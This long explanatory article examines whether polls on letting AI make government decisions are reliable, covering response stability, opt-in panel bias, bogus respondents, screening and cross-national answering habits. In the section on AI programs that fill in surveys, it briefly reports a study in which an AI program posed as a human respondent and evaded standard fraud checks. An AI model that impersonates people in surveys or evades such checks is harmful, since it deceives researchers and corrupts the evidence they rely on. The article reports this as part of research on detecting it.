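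Strong feelings are also a doubtful sign of a settled opinion. In the experiment by Elkjær and Wlezien, 79% of the people who took a side on the estate tax were fairly or extremely sure of their answer, although more than a third of those offered a "don't know" option chose it. Offering the option raised average confidence among those who still took a side, most of all on the estate tax, which suggests that it removed some of the guesses. But even people who had probably never thought about the tax seem to have easily felt sure of their answers. Voters like that could be among both the 20% who strongly supported AI control of policy and the 34% who strongly opposed it.

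The share of opponents who change their minds over time would be better evidence, and Pew's results suggest that some opposition is not firmly held. In August 2024, 63% of Americans said AI would never reach a point where they would trust it to make important decisions for them. Ten months later, 54% said so. The share who said it would reach that point stayed at 13%, while the share who were not sure rose from 23% to 33%.

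## Would the same people give the same answer again?

In both 2024 and 2025, Pew Research Center found that 13% of Americans expected to trust AI with important decisions someday, but they may not have been the same people each year. To find out how many people keep their answers, researchers have to interview the same people more than once, in a panel study.

### How a steady total can hide changing answers

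Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether an AI should replace most lawmakers. Of these, 400 have an opinion and always give it, 100 in favour and 300 against. The other 600 have no opinion and answer as if they were tossing a coin. A month later, the pollster asks all of them again. On average, the answers would look like this:

| | Yes the second time | No the second time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
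| Yes the first time | 250 | 150 | 400 |
| No the first time | 150 | 450 | 600 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Although 30% of people changed their answer between the two interviews, support is 40% in both, almost the same as in the Heartland poll. Only 100 of the 400 supporters in each interview actually favour the idea, but a pollster who saw only the totals could easily take the 40% for a settled view.

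### Converse's panel

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center interviewed the same Americans about their party loyalties and about policies such as foreign aid and school desegregation. Philip Converse used these interviews, in 1964 and again in 1970, as his main evidence that many people have no real opinion on political issues.

On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, and about 10 in 20 would have done so if everyone had answered at random. Converse guessed that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would take the same side twice. Nobody had interviewed them repeatedly, so he based this on how well their survey answers matched their votes.

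People's party loyalties were far steadier than their views on any policy. Among the policies, answers were steadiest on school desegregation and least steady on whether government or private business should run things like housing and electric power.

Converse found that people's answers from 1956 predicted their answers from 1960 just as well as their answers from 1958 did. That would not happen if everyone had a real opinion and 35% changed sides every two years. After four years, about 42% would never have changed and another 12% would have changed twice, ending up where they started. So about 55% would give the same answer in 1960 as in 1956, compared with 65% over two years.

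To explain this, Converse proposed that the public consists of two groups. One has fixed opinions and the other answers at random every time, so a longer gap between interviews makes no difference to either. If a share s of people have fixed opinions and the rest choose at random between two options, half of the rest will repeat their answer by luck:

share who repeat their answer = s + (1 − s)/2

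The share of people who hold an opinion, s, is twice the share who repeat their answer, minus one. If 70% repeat their answer, only 40% hold an opinion. The other 60% are guessing, and half of them guess the same way twice by chance. If 13 in 20 people repeat their answer, 30% hold an opinion, and if 18 in 20 repeat it, 80% hold one.

The model fitted the answers to the question on housing and power almost perfectly. It fitted the answers to the other questions less well, and Converse suspected that a small third group had genuinely changed their minds on those.

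The formula assumes that people who guess are equally likely to say yes or no, which seems doubtful for a question that gives reasons to say yes. If 70% of the guessers say yes each time, 58% of them will repeat their answer by luck rather than 50%. The share of the public with a real opinion would then be about 29% instead of 40%, because more of the repeated answers would be guesses.

### Were the questions at fault?

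In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) argued that people have fairly steady opinions, but survey questions and answer options are too vague to capture them. Someone with a mild view could reasonably choose "agree" one year and "disagree" two years later. Achen estimated how much error this vagueness causes and found that it accounted for nearly all the inconsistency in Converse's data.

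Both explanations can fit the same data, as a simplified version of the calculation shows. A correlation of 1 between two interviews means that people keep exactly the same positions relative to one another, and 0 means that the first answers are no guide to the second. Suppose the correlation is 0.4 for every pair of interviews. If everyone has an opinion and the question adds random error, then:

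correlation between two interviews = reliability × steadiness of opinions between them

The steadiness of people's opinions over four years is their steadiness over the first two years multiplied by their steadiness over the next two. The four-year correlation can only equal the two-year correlations if steadiness is 1 in both periods, which leaves a reliability of 0.4. So the same three correlations could mean that most people are guessing, or that everyone has a perfectly steady opinion that the question measures badly.

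To choose between these explanations, researchers can check whose answers are unsteady. Converse found that people who had brought up a subject without prompting gave much steadier answers on it, almost as steady as party loyalties. Converse argued that the wording couldn't be the main problem, since the same wording worked for people who cared. But Achen found that different kinds of people differed only slightly in how well they understood the questions. Achen also pointed out that Converse had reworded the questions for members of Congress because they found the simple versions so hard to answer. Ordinary respondents presumably had trouble with the simple versions too.

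Party loyalty may also look more persistent than views on policy partly because of how the questions are asked. *The Impact of Verbal Labeling of Response Alternatives and Branching* examines how reliability depends on labeling every answer option in words and on splitting a question into steps. Its findings add to doubts that party loyalty really is more persistent.

If vague questions cause most of the trouble, averaging several questions on the same subject should help, because random errors partly cancel out. In 2008 the political scientists Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder used this method and argued that most of the public has stable opinions on broad areas of policy. A standard formula gives the size of the benefit. If one question has reliability r, the average of k similar questions has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Starting from 0.4:

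| Number of questions averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.93 |

Some political scientists remain unconvinced that averaging someone's answers to many questions reveals their opinions on specific issues. The average can show that a person generally wants the government to do more, even if that person has no view on public housing. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the questions share, such as people's tendency to agree with any statement.

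### Polls that rely on a single question

Most of the polls on AI in government ask a single question about each proposal, and ask it only once. Converse would say that many of the supporters in the resulting 41% or 51% have no opinion, and that the pollster should try to identify them and leave them out. Achen would say that most of them do have an opinion, and that the pollster should ask several clearer questions.

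Achen's explanation fits the Heartland poll's vague wording, because even someone with a firm principle might answer differently depending on how they understood "advanced" or "most". Converse's explanation fits the subject, because the question about AI lawmakers resembles the one on housing and power. Both ask who should run something, in terms far from daily life, and most people have probably had little reason to think about either.

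Both views are probably partly right. Some people seem to answer from a principle, while the experiments show that others will give opinions even on laws that researchers made up.

Unreliable answers also make opinions look less related than they are. If the true correlation between distrust of politicians and support for AI government were 0.5, and each question had a reliability of 0.4, the poll would show a correlation of only 0.2. A weak correlation in the published data is therefore poor evidence that distrust has little to do with support for AI government.

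People can also give steady answers because they tend to agree with statements in general, but Achen could largely rule this out. On civil rights, for example, people had to agree with one statement and disagree with another to give two liberal answers, and their answers to the two were still closely related. The same check isn't possible with the Heartland questions, because yes was the pro-AI answer to all three.

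### Pew's repeated question

Pew's question about trusting AI concerns the respondent's own decisions, but it is one of the few questions on delegating decisions that a pollster has repeated word for word. "Yes" stayed at 13%, while "no" fell from 63% to 54% and "not sure" rose from 23% to 33%.

Even if the same people answered both times, we could learn very little about individuals from these totals. At least 10% must have changed their answer, because "not sure" grew by 10 points. As many as 83% could have changed, because only 17% must have answered "no" both times. If people's answers in 2025 had nothing to do with their answers in 2024, about 57% would have changed. Pew draws its surveys from a standing panel, so some people probably answered both times, and matching their answers would show where in this range the actual figure falls.

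Although more Americans became unsure whether AI would ever deserve their trust, they don't seem to have become less certain about AI in general. Over the same ten months, Pew found that the share who wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives rose from 55% to 61%, while the share who weren't sure about this fell from 26% to 21%. Some may have become less sure about trusting AI because they had rejected AI decisions based on how well it worked in 2024, and it had improved since.

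Averages can hide large changes in how people answer. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) reports nearly identical averages for whether people in Pew's surveys feel excited or concerned about AI: 2.272 in 2021, 2.307 in 2022 and 2.274 in 2024. Yet the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% to 51% between 2021 and 2024. The averages match a scoring of 1 for "more excited", 2 for "more concerned" and 3 for "equally concerned and excited", which puts the middle position at the end of the scale. If "equally concerned and excited" is scored 2 and "more concerned" 3, the average rises from 2.19 in 2021 to 2.40 in 2024.

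### Panels on attitudes to AI

No published panel study appears to have tracked the same people's views on whether AI should make government decisions, though several have tracked attitudes to AI more generally.

One of the longest surveys to question the same people repeatedly comes from IWM Tübingen, a German research institute. According to its *AI Trends Wave6 Survey*, participants in the sixth and last round had taken the previous five. IWM Tübingen's *Database API Reference* (2025) lists the questions, including a set on AI in decision-making and another on how comfortable people are delegating different types of task to AI. The researchers asked both sets in every round, so the data could show how steady individual views on delegation are.

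The same document reports Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people answer the questions in a set consistently. It was between 0.91 and 0.94 for the questions on decision-making and between 0.82 and 0.87 for those on delegation. These scores are high, but they measure consistency within one sitting, which could come from a settled opinion, a passing mood or a habit of ticking the same box.

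*A four-wave longitudinal study on attitudes toward the use of AI* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2025) tracked attitudes over four rounds in 12 areas of life, including medicine, education and traffic. Separating the areas matters because someone could steadily favour AI in traffic control but be undecided about AI in schools.

Other surveys with several rounds measure only the change in overall opinion. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares 1,514 Swiss respondents from before the launch of ChatGPT with 1,488 from after it, and finds that acceptance of AI fell. The comparison treats the rounds as separate samples, so it can't show whether a few people turned against AI or many people switched in both directions.

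Long-running household panels, which interview the same families for years, would be well suited to filling the gap. But Gnambs, Griese and Zinn (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Experience and Attitude Survey (AIEAS)*, note that these panels have rarely asked individuals about AI, and offer a short questionnaire designed for such panels.

A smaller test would be cheap. A pollster could ask 1,000 people a neutral question about AI and lawmakers, then ask them again a month later. If 70% repeated their answer, the margin of error would be about 3 points. On Converse's model, the share with a real opinion would then be between about 34% and 46%, because converting to that share doubles the margin of error. The pollster would need at least a third interview to tell real changes of mind from random switching, as Zaller and Feldman point out.

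### Opinions before and after discussion

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a group of people, give them balanced material, let them discuss it and question experts, then survey them again. The second survey measures what people think after hearing the arguments, which may be more informative than their first reaction when the subject is unfamiliar.

The largest such exercise on AI with detailed results was a weekend of online discussions about how chatbots should behave, organised in October 2023 by Meta, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports how many of the 1,545 participants thought AI has a positive impact.

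| Country | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 points |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 points |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 points |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 points |

The majorities in Brazil, Germany and Spain held, and the even split in the United States became a small majority. These are net changes, so more individuals probably changed their answers than these figures show. Participants in Spain and the United States also became more critical of chatbots in one respect, as agreement that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points.

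Some of the change may have come from using chatbots rather than from the arguments, because the share who had ever used one rose by 7 to 12 points. The participants were also more willing than most to take part. YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels, of whom about a third were interested in the discussions and 9.4% took part. Chang and colleagues also surveyed 1,108 people twice without inviting them to the discussions. These people had expressed interest too, which makes the comparison fairer, but neither group is necessarily typical of the public.

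Later deliberative polls came closer to the subject of delegation. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed rules for algorithms that make decisions about work, healthcare and housing. They considered how to regulate these algorithms, not whether to hand government over to them.

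A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. They were more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. In 2024, IE University's respondents also preferred supervised AI.

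Discussion might not raise support for AI in government the way it raised optimism about AI in 2023. In the British experiment on public services, about two thirds of those who read about a risk wanted less AI. The Meta forum dealt with chatbots, which people can choose not to use, but people can't opt out of the laws a legislature passes. A deliberative poll on AI lawmakers would show which result is the better guide, but no one seems to have held one.

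## Who is answering, and are they answering in earnest?

Researchers can learn from repeated interviews whether people's answers are steady, but not whether respondents resemble the public or are answering sincerely. Both are doubtful in the opt-in samples behind several polls that report high support for AI in government. People who like technology may be more likely to sign up, and some participants click through surveys for the money without giving their views.

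### How opt-in panels recruit and pay

Panel companies advertise on social media, search engines and in video games, offering cash or rewards for completing surveys, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science*. AAPOR (2022), the professional association of American pollsters, says that people join on the company's website and give personal details, which the company later uses to pick members for particular surveys. Some pollsters skip the panel and use "river sampling", in which people who click on an advertisement or pop-up go straight to a survey.

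YouGov pays its members only about 30 to 60 cents for a short survey. They receive 500 to 1,000 points, and 25,000 points buy a $15 gift card. Sunshine Hillygus, a political scientist at Duke University, told Undark that a short opt-in poll can cost the pollster as little as $1 per response, and that a high-quality random-sample survey costs 50 to 500 times as much.

Many people join opt-in survey panels in good faith, but anyone can open several accounts under false names. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, who oversaw the centre's survey methods at the time, imagines someone earning $30,000 a month from five automated accounts that each complete 200 surveys a day for $1 apiece. Pew chooses its own panel members by post and gives them fewer than two surveys a month, paying an average of $11 each, so cheating there would earn about $22 a month.

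### More enthusiasts than in the public

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest measurement of how far an opt-in sample can lean towards AI. The researchers ran online discussions in which Americans learned about a subject, wrote their own answers and voted on other people's, to draft guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. They recruited participants through Prolific, paid them $12 to $15 an hour and balanced the sample to match the census.

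The balancing worked fairly well for age and sex, but not for opinions about AI. The table compares about 1,000 participants in the final discussion on medical advice with a Pew survey from the same year.

| Feeling about AI | Americans (Pew) | Participants | Participants who supported the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 10% | 31% | 87% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 36% | 43% | 78% |
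| More concerned than excited | 52% | 26% | 54% |

Overall, 75% of participants supported the guidelines. If their feelings about AI had matched those in Pew's survey, the figure would have been about 65% (0.10 × 87 + 0.36 × 78 + 0.52 × 54). Konya and colleagues therefore estimate that they may have overstated support by up to 10 points. They assume that Pew's figures are right, that opinion hadn't changed since Pew's survey, and that enthusiasm for AI is the only imbalance that matters. But the sample was unbalanced in other ways too. For example, about 40% of participants had no religion, compared with 24% of Americans.

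These guidelines restrict what chatbots may do, so even people worried about AI had reason to support them. Worried people have much less reason to support letting AI govern, so a sample with too many AI enthusiasts could inflate support for it by a larger proportion. The Collective Intelligence Project also recruits through Prolific, so its 36.6% may be too high for the same reason, though the comparison with Pew covers only Americans.

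### Respondents who aren't trying

*Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020) draws on more than 60,000 interviews that Pew collected from six online sources. Three were opt-in panels or marketplaces, one was a website that pays people for small tasks, and two were panels that recruit from randomly selected home addresses. The researchers counted people as bogus if they took the survey more than once, said they lived outside the United States, repeatedly gave written answers unrelated to the question, or approved of everything.

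Bogus respondents made up 7% of the sample from the task website, 4% to 6% of the opt-in panels and 1% of the address-based panels. Their answers skewed toward approval rather than being random. Of those the researchers identified, 78% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president and 84% approved of Barack Obama's health care law. Some answered political questions with "Great product", perhaps because they assumed they were doing market research. Others, when asked what they would like leaders in Washington to get done, pasted in passages from biographies of George Washington.

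Removing these people lowered the share who thought the country was heading in the right direction by 2 points in the opt-in panels. A change that small would matter little for most poll results, but bogus respondents aren't spread evenly across the population. In the same data, 30% of them claimed to be Hispanic, compared with 10% of all respondents. They may tick "yes" to a question about Hispanic origin as they do to any other, or they may hope to qualify for more surveys, because researchers particularly want young and Hispanic people.

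In February 2022 Pew asked an opt-in sample whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Twelve percent of adults under 30 said yes, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic (Pew Research Center, 2024), though the true share is close to zero.

Who answers a poll can greatly change its results. In a YouGov poll for The Economist in December 2023, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". Pew repeated the question in January 2024, with the same wording and format, in a random sample of 5,140 adults, and 3% of those under 30 agreed. Opposition to abortion in that age group was also lower in Pew's sample, at 23% compared with 48%. Douglas Rivers, YouGov's chief scientist, told Undark that the team had relaxed its standards to find enough young people and should have excluded about half of the under-30s.

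Bogus answers can also create a false trend. In 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, announced that monthly churchgoing in England and Wales had risen from 8% in 2018 to 12%, with growth among the young. Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses* explains that the charity withdrew the report after YouGov found fraudulent answers in its 2024 data. Pew Research Center pointed out that the British Social Attitudes survey had shown no such revival. In that survey, churchgoing Christians made up 8% of people aged 18 to 34 in 2018 and 6% in 2024. YouGov's *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* acknowledges that fraudulent respondents tend to have a bigger impact in harder-to-reach groups.

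### How bogus answers change a percentage

If a share b of the sample is bogus, the result of a yes-or-no question is a weighted average of the genuine answers and the bogus ones:

observed support = (1 − b) × true support + b × yes rate of bogus respondents

Suppose that 10% of respondents are bogus and that 80% of them say yes, which is roughly how often Pew's bogus respondents approved of Trump and of Obama's law. If a poll then shows 41% support, true support is about 37% (0.9 × 37 + 0.1 × 80 ≈ 41). But an idea that only 3% of people support would poll at about 11% (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 80 = 10.7).

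The error in a poll result equals the share of answers that are bogus multiplied by the difference between the bogus yes rate and true support. If 80% of bogus answers were yes, they would distort results most for rare opinions and would not change the result for a belief that 80% of people hold.

| Share of bogus respondents | True support if the poll shows 41% | What the poll shows if true support is 3% |
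|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 7% |
| 10% | 37% | 11% |
| 18% | 32% | 17% |
| 30% | 24% | 26% |
| 50% | 2% | 42% |

The 80% is an assumption, and the YouGov poll suggests that the rate at which bogus respondents say yes varies by question. If half of its under-30s were bogus, 37% of those bogus respondents must have agreed that the Holocaust is a myth to raise the overall rate from 3% to 20%. On abortion, 73% of them must have chosen an answer opposing it. If bogus respondents backed AI lawmakers only 37% of the time, they would barely change the Heartland result, because everyone else backed them at a similar rate.

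### Should readers distrust all opt-in polls?

The political scientist John Sides disagreed with people who concluded from the Holocaust result that opt-in polls are worthless. In *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* (*Good Authority*, 2024), he pointed out that opt-in polls were more accurate than random-sample polls in the 2020 presidential election. YouGov, whose panel produced the mistake, is one of the better firms in the field. Sides argued that the effect of the sampling method depends on the topic and the group surveyed, and that readers should be wary of any single finding about a small group and a controversial subject.

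Rivers adds that random sampling has lost much of its advantage now that a good response rate is about 2%. Kennedy, from the opposing camp, partly agrees with Sides. She accepts in the Pew interview that opt-in polls may do about as well as random-sample polls at measuring what all adults think of a president, but says they have produced serious errors about young adults and about rare behaviours and beliefs.

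By either account, the Heartland poll needs checking. It sampled only voters under 40, and it asked about an idea that few people in Pew's random sample of Americans support.

### Can pollsters screen them out?

Ordinary checks catch few bogus respondents. In Pew's 2020 data, 84% of them passed a question that told them to pick a particular answer, and 87% passed a check for answering too fast.

Pew has since tested three newer methods for identifying bogus respondents. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed a November 2024 survey of 11,114 American adults from Lucid, the online marketplace where researchers have also found people unusually ready to agree with opposite statements. The first method was to ask trap questions whose true answer was almost certainly no, such as whether people used Fizzypress, a social network that doesn't exist,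 or had visited the International Space Station. The second was a commercial program that questions people before the survey and examines their devices. The third was to ask for names and addresses and look them up in a database of registered voters.

Mercer judged the methods partly by how many of the remaining respondents said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions, which almost nobody could do truthfully. Another measure was the order effect, or how many more people chose an answer when it was listed first.

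| Screening method | Share of sample removed | Yes to 10 or more of 15 questions | Average order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 7 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 3 points |
| Commercial program | 48% | 2% | 4 points |
| Voter database | 64% | 12% | 9 points |

Matching people to the voter database made the data worse. About half the sample refused to give their details, and most of those who refused were genuine. Only 3% of them said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who gave their details. Some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter, who may have been someone else.

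Trap questions worked about as well as the commercial program and removed far fewer people. They still left an order effect of 3 points, so some careless answers probably remained. In the trap questions, 18% of the sample claimed at least one impossible thing. This suggests that the problem has grown or that this marketplace is worse than the panels Pew tested in 2019, but the 18% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 4% to 7% because the definitions differ.

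### AI programs that fill in surveys

Fraudsters may no longer need to answer surveys themselves. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI program that completes surveys on its own and evades standard checks. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a human.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that a program that can finish a survey when given the link is much less of a threat than one that can stay on a real panel without being caught. Companies such as Prolific keep a history of each member and look for suspicious patterns across surveys, and Westwood didn't test the program against those defences. One of the reply's five co-authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

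Available counts suggest that AI chatbots are still rare among respondents on most survey platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that researchers collected about 4,800 responses through 12 companies and found that under 1% contained text that a human probably hadn't written. At a thirteenth company, about 16% of 400 responses looked suspect. Prolific funded the work and created the detection tool, so it had an interest in the result, but the difference between companies is still a reason for caution when buying a sample of unknown origin.

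In experiments reported in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), AI agents that operate a web browser often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer surveys meant for people. Low pay has also protected surveys, since running an agent could cost more than the reward. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) warns that inexpensive, freely available agents remove much of that protection, so today's counts of AI respondents are a poor guide to future numbers.

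Nobody appears to have measured how these programs answer questions about AI lawmakers. The formula for bogus respondents still applies, but the share of programs answering yes could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If programs made up 16% of a sample and true support were 41%, the poll would show 34% support if the programs always opposed the idea and 50% if they always backed it.

### How Rasmussen found its young voters

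Rasmussen Reports uses an automated system to play recorded questions to randomly selected landline numbers. To reach people without a landline, it interviews "randomly selected participants from a demographically diverse panel" online, according to its *Methodology*. Its *FAQs (Frequently Asked Questions)* adds that internet panels supply a sizable percentage of its daily sample and reach younger people.

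Rasmussen doesn't explain in these descriptions how people join the panels or who runs them. It says readers can't sign up for its polls because respondents must be randomly selected, but people drawn at random from a volunteer panel are still volunteers. Few panels recruit their members at random, and those that do are much smaller, as AAPOR notes. Rasmussen needed 1,496 likely voters under 40 in three days, and landlines mostly miss that age group, so most of the respondents probably came from opt-in panels.

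### Bogus answers or real differences?

The table shows how support for AI control of policy varied, based on Rasmussen Reports' published breakdown. Each percentage combines strong and moderate support and may be off by one point because of rounding.

| Group | People | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 | 374 | 48% |
| Aged 25 to 29 | 359 | 53% |
| Aged 30 to 34 | 389 | 36% |
| Aged 35 to 39 | 374 | 27% |
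| White | 928 | 33% |
| Black | 224 | 49% |
| Hispanic | 224 | 59% |
| Met someone from a dating app in the past year | 423 | 59% |
| Did not | 1,009 | 33% |
| Currently a student | 359 | 57% |
| Not a student | 1,071 | 35% |

Support was highest among people under 30 and Hispanic people, the two groups that bogus respondents most often claim to belong to. It was also much higher among people who said yes to unrelated questions about dating apps and studying. Students and people who use dating apps tend to be young, but support didn't reach 57% in any age group, so age can't explain all of the difference. Respondents who say yes to everything would produce this pattern, but so might a real link, if people who use dating apps are more comfortable with technology.

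The answers about Trump are harder to explain as sincere. Of the 368 people who strongly approved of his performance as president, 24% (about 88 people, or 6% of the whole sample) said they had voted for Kamala Harris a year earlier, compared with 15% of those who somewhat approved. Some of the 88 may have changed their minds, but real converts would be more likely to approve only somewhat. "Strongly approve" is also the first answer in the published list, and careless respondents tend to click the first answer.

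This casts doubt on the poll's finding that conservatives were about twice as keen on AI control as liberals. The question on political views lists "very conservative" first. If online respondents saw the answers in that order, people who always clicked the top answer would have counted as conservatives, as strong admirers of Trump and as strong supporters of AI lawmakers.

Real differences between age groups probably explain part of the pattern too. Support fell by half between the late twenties and the late thirties, but the order effect in Mercer's data was almost as large among people aged 30 to 49 (10 points) as among those under 30 (11 points). If bogus answers were the only cause, support should have fallen less. IE University also found in 2024 that the share who would let an app vote for them declined steadily with age, although its sample was probably opt-in as well. Caucus AI's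 *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a Change Research poll in which young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to plan to ask chatbots about politics. People who already consult AI about politics may be more willing to let it govern.

Hispanic respondents failed Mercer's trap questions at a rate 22 points higher than white respondents. If the same were true of the Heartland poll, and bogus respondents said yes 80% of the time, then by the formula bogus answers would account for about 10 points of the 26-point gap between Hispanic and white support, leaving about 16 points unexplained.

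If 10% to 18% of the whole sample were bogus respondents, they would account for about 4 to 9 of the 41 points. The true share could be higher, since people who claim to be young are more often bogus, or lower if many respondents answered by telephone. These points can't be added to an estimate for the tendency to agree, because bogus respondents who say yes to everything would be counted twice.

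Bogus answers alone are unlikely to explain the difference from Pew. If 80% of bogus respondents say yes, about 43% of the sample would have to be bogus to reduce the poll's 41% to 11%, the most that Pew's results allow for people under 40. Bogus respondents who backed AI control of the largest militaries would then be 34% of the sample, which is almost all of the 35% support the poll found.

Rasmussen could narrow the range by publishing its telephone and online results separately, though few people under 40 have a landline and the telephone group may be too small to compare. In a new poll, it could ask whether respondents use Fizzypress and then recalculate support without those who say they do.

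## Can results from different countries be compared?

In IE University's 2021 poll of 11 countries, 51% of Europeans favoured giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm, but results varied widely by country. About two thirds of Spaniards were in favour, while about two thirds of Britons were against. The table adds two other questions from the same survey, in which people chose whether a human or an AI should make a decision about them.

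| Country | In favour of AI seats | Strongly in favour | Prefer an AI to decide their welfare payments | Prefer an AI to decide their work visa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75% | 15% | about 50% | 45% |
| Spain | 66% | 34% | 41% | 37% |
| Italy | 59% | 29% | 37% | 35% |
| Estonia | 56% | 10% | 37% | 45% |
| Poland | 55% | 20% | 31% | 34% |
| France | 52% | 18% | 24% | 27% |
| Sweden | 47% | 10% | 32% | 32% |
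| Germany | 46% | 15% | 24% | 29% |
| Netherlands | 44% | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| United States | 40% | 8% | 30% | 35% |
| Britain | 31% | 4% | 22% | 24% |

If IE University divided its 2,769 respondents evenly, it questioned about 252 people per country. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error is about 6 points for a result near 50% and about 9 points for the difference between two countries. Only China, Spain and Italy therefore had a clear majority in favour, and only Britain and the United States had a clear majority against. The other six results, including the reported majority in favour in Estonia and the reported majorities against in Germany and the Netherlands, lie between 44% and 56%, which is too close to an even split for samples this small to show which side had the majority. The Global Dialogues can't be used to compare countries at all, since their ninth round had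 an average of 16 participants per country.

Chance alone can't explain the spread. If people in all 11 countries held the same view, the results would typically fall about 3 points from the common figure, but the actual results fall about 12 points from their average. The countries must differ in some way, though not necessarily in their views on AI.

### Habits of answering

The tendency to agree is one of several answering habits that researchers call response styles. Others include preferring the ends or the middle of a scale. These habits vary between countries as well as between individuals. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) reports that, in a comparison of 26 countries, people in Northern and Western Europe agreed less and disagreed more than people in Southern Europe and most of Latin America, with France in between. Chinese respondents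 seldom disagreed or chose the extremes. Japanese respondents agreed least of all and chose the midpoint most.

IE University's results follow this pattern closely. Spain and Italy had the highest support in Europe, France was in the middle, and Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain had the lowest. In China, 60% chose "somewhat in favour" and only 15% "strongly in favour", while in Spain 34% chose "strongly in favour". Poland fits less well, because Harzing found Poles inclined to disagree, yet 55% of them favoured the algorithm in IE University's poll.

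Real opinions could follow the same geography, so the match doesn't prove that answering habits produced the ranking. To tell the two apart, researchers need to check answers against something outside the survey. *Response Styles In Rating Scales* (2004) did this with marketing surveys from six countries. Agreement and extreme answers were more common in Greece, Italy and Spain than in France, Germany and Britain, and the ratings conflicted with national consumer statistics and with what people said they did. Answers about an AI parliament can't be checked this way because there is no behaviour to compare them with.

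The tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content may be weaker on questions about government. Van Dijk, Datema and colleagues (2009), in *Acquiescence and Extremity in Cross-National Surveys*, scored people from −1, for disagreeing with everything, to 1, for agreeing with everything, whether the statements were worded positively or negatively. Across 16 countries, the average was 0.20 on social inequality but only 0.07 on the role of government, the lowest of five subjects. The government questions were from 1996 and covered familiar matters, such as whether ordinary citizens influence politics. People may agree out of habit more often when the subject is an algorithm in parliament. Van Dijk and colleagues also found that this tendency was weaker in richer countries, which would make support look higher in poorer ones.

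Pollsters can't correct for response style by subtracting a fixed number of points for each country. Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, found that national differences in response style change with the format of the question. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, found the same kind of instability among 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. Agreement was strongest in cultures that favour harmony and similarity when people rated statements, but in cultures that favour self-reliance when they compared themselves with descriptions of other people. National response styles are still partly consistent across surveys. Smith had earlier estimated national agreement from several surveys with different questions and samples, and most of the estimates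 correlated at between 0.5 and 0.7.

### Words and parliaments

IE University's report prints its questions only in English, so readers can't check the translations, and small differences in wording could affect the answers. For example, a German poll might translate "somewhat in favour" as "eher dafür", which is closer to "rather in favour", while a Spanish poll might use "algo a favor", which is closer to "a little in favour". Someone who only slightly supports the idea could choose the Spanish phrase but not the German one.

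"Artificial intelligence" is easier to translate, but people in different countries may picture different machines when they hear it. In the same survey, 78% of Estonians said they would rather receive a package from a robot than from a human, compared with 35% of Europeans overall. Estonia has a well-known maker of delivery robots, so many respondents there may have pictured robots they had seen on the pavement.

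Other international surveys have described AI in different ways. In 2019 the pollster Gallup asked about "machines or robots that can think and make decisions". In 2025 Pew Research Center described AI as designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech. Someone who fears thinking robots might not object to speech recognition.

A common safeguard is back-translation, in which one translator translates the questionnaire into the local language and another, working separately, translates it back into English. Comparing the two English versions catches errors, but a phrase can come back unchanged and still sound warmer in one language than in another. Having everyone answer in English doesn't solve the problem either. Harzing found that this makes countries look more alike than they do when people answer in their own language.

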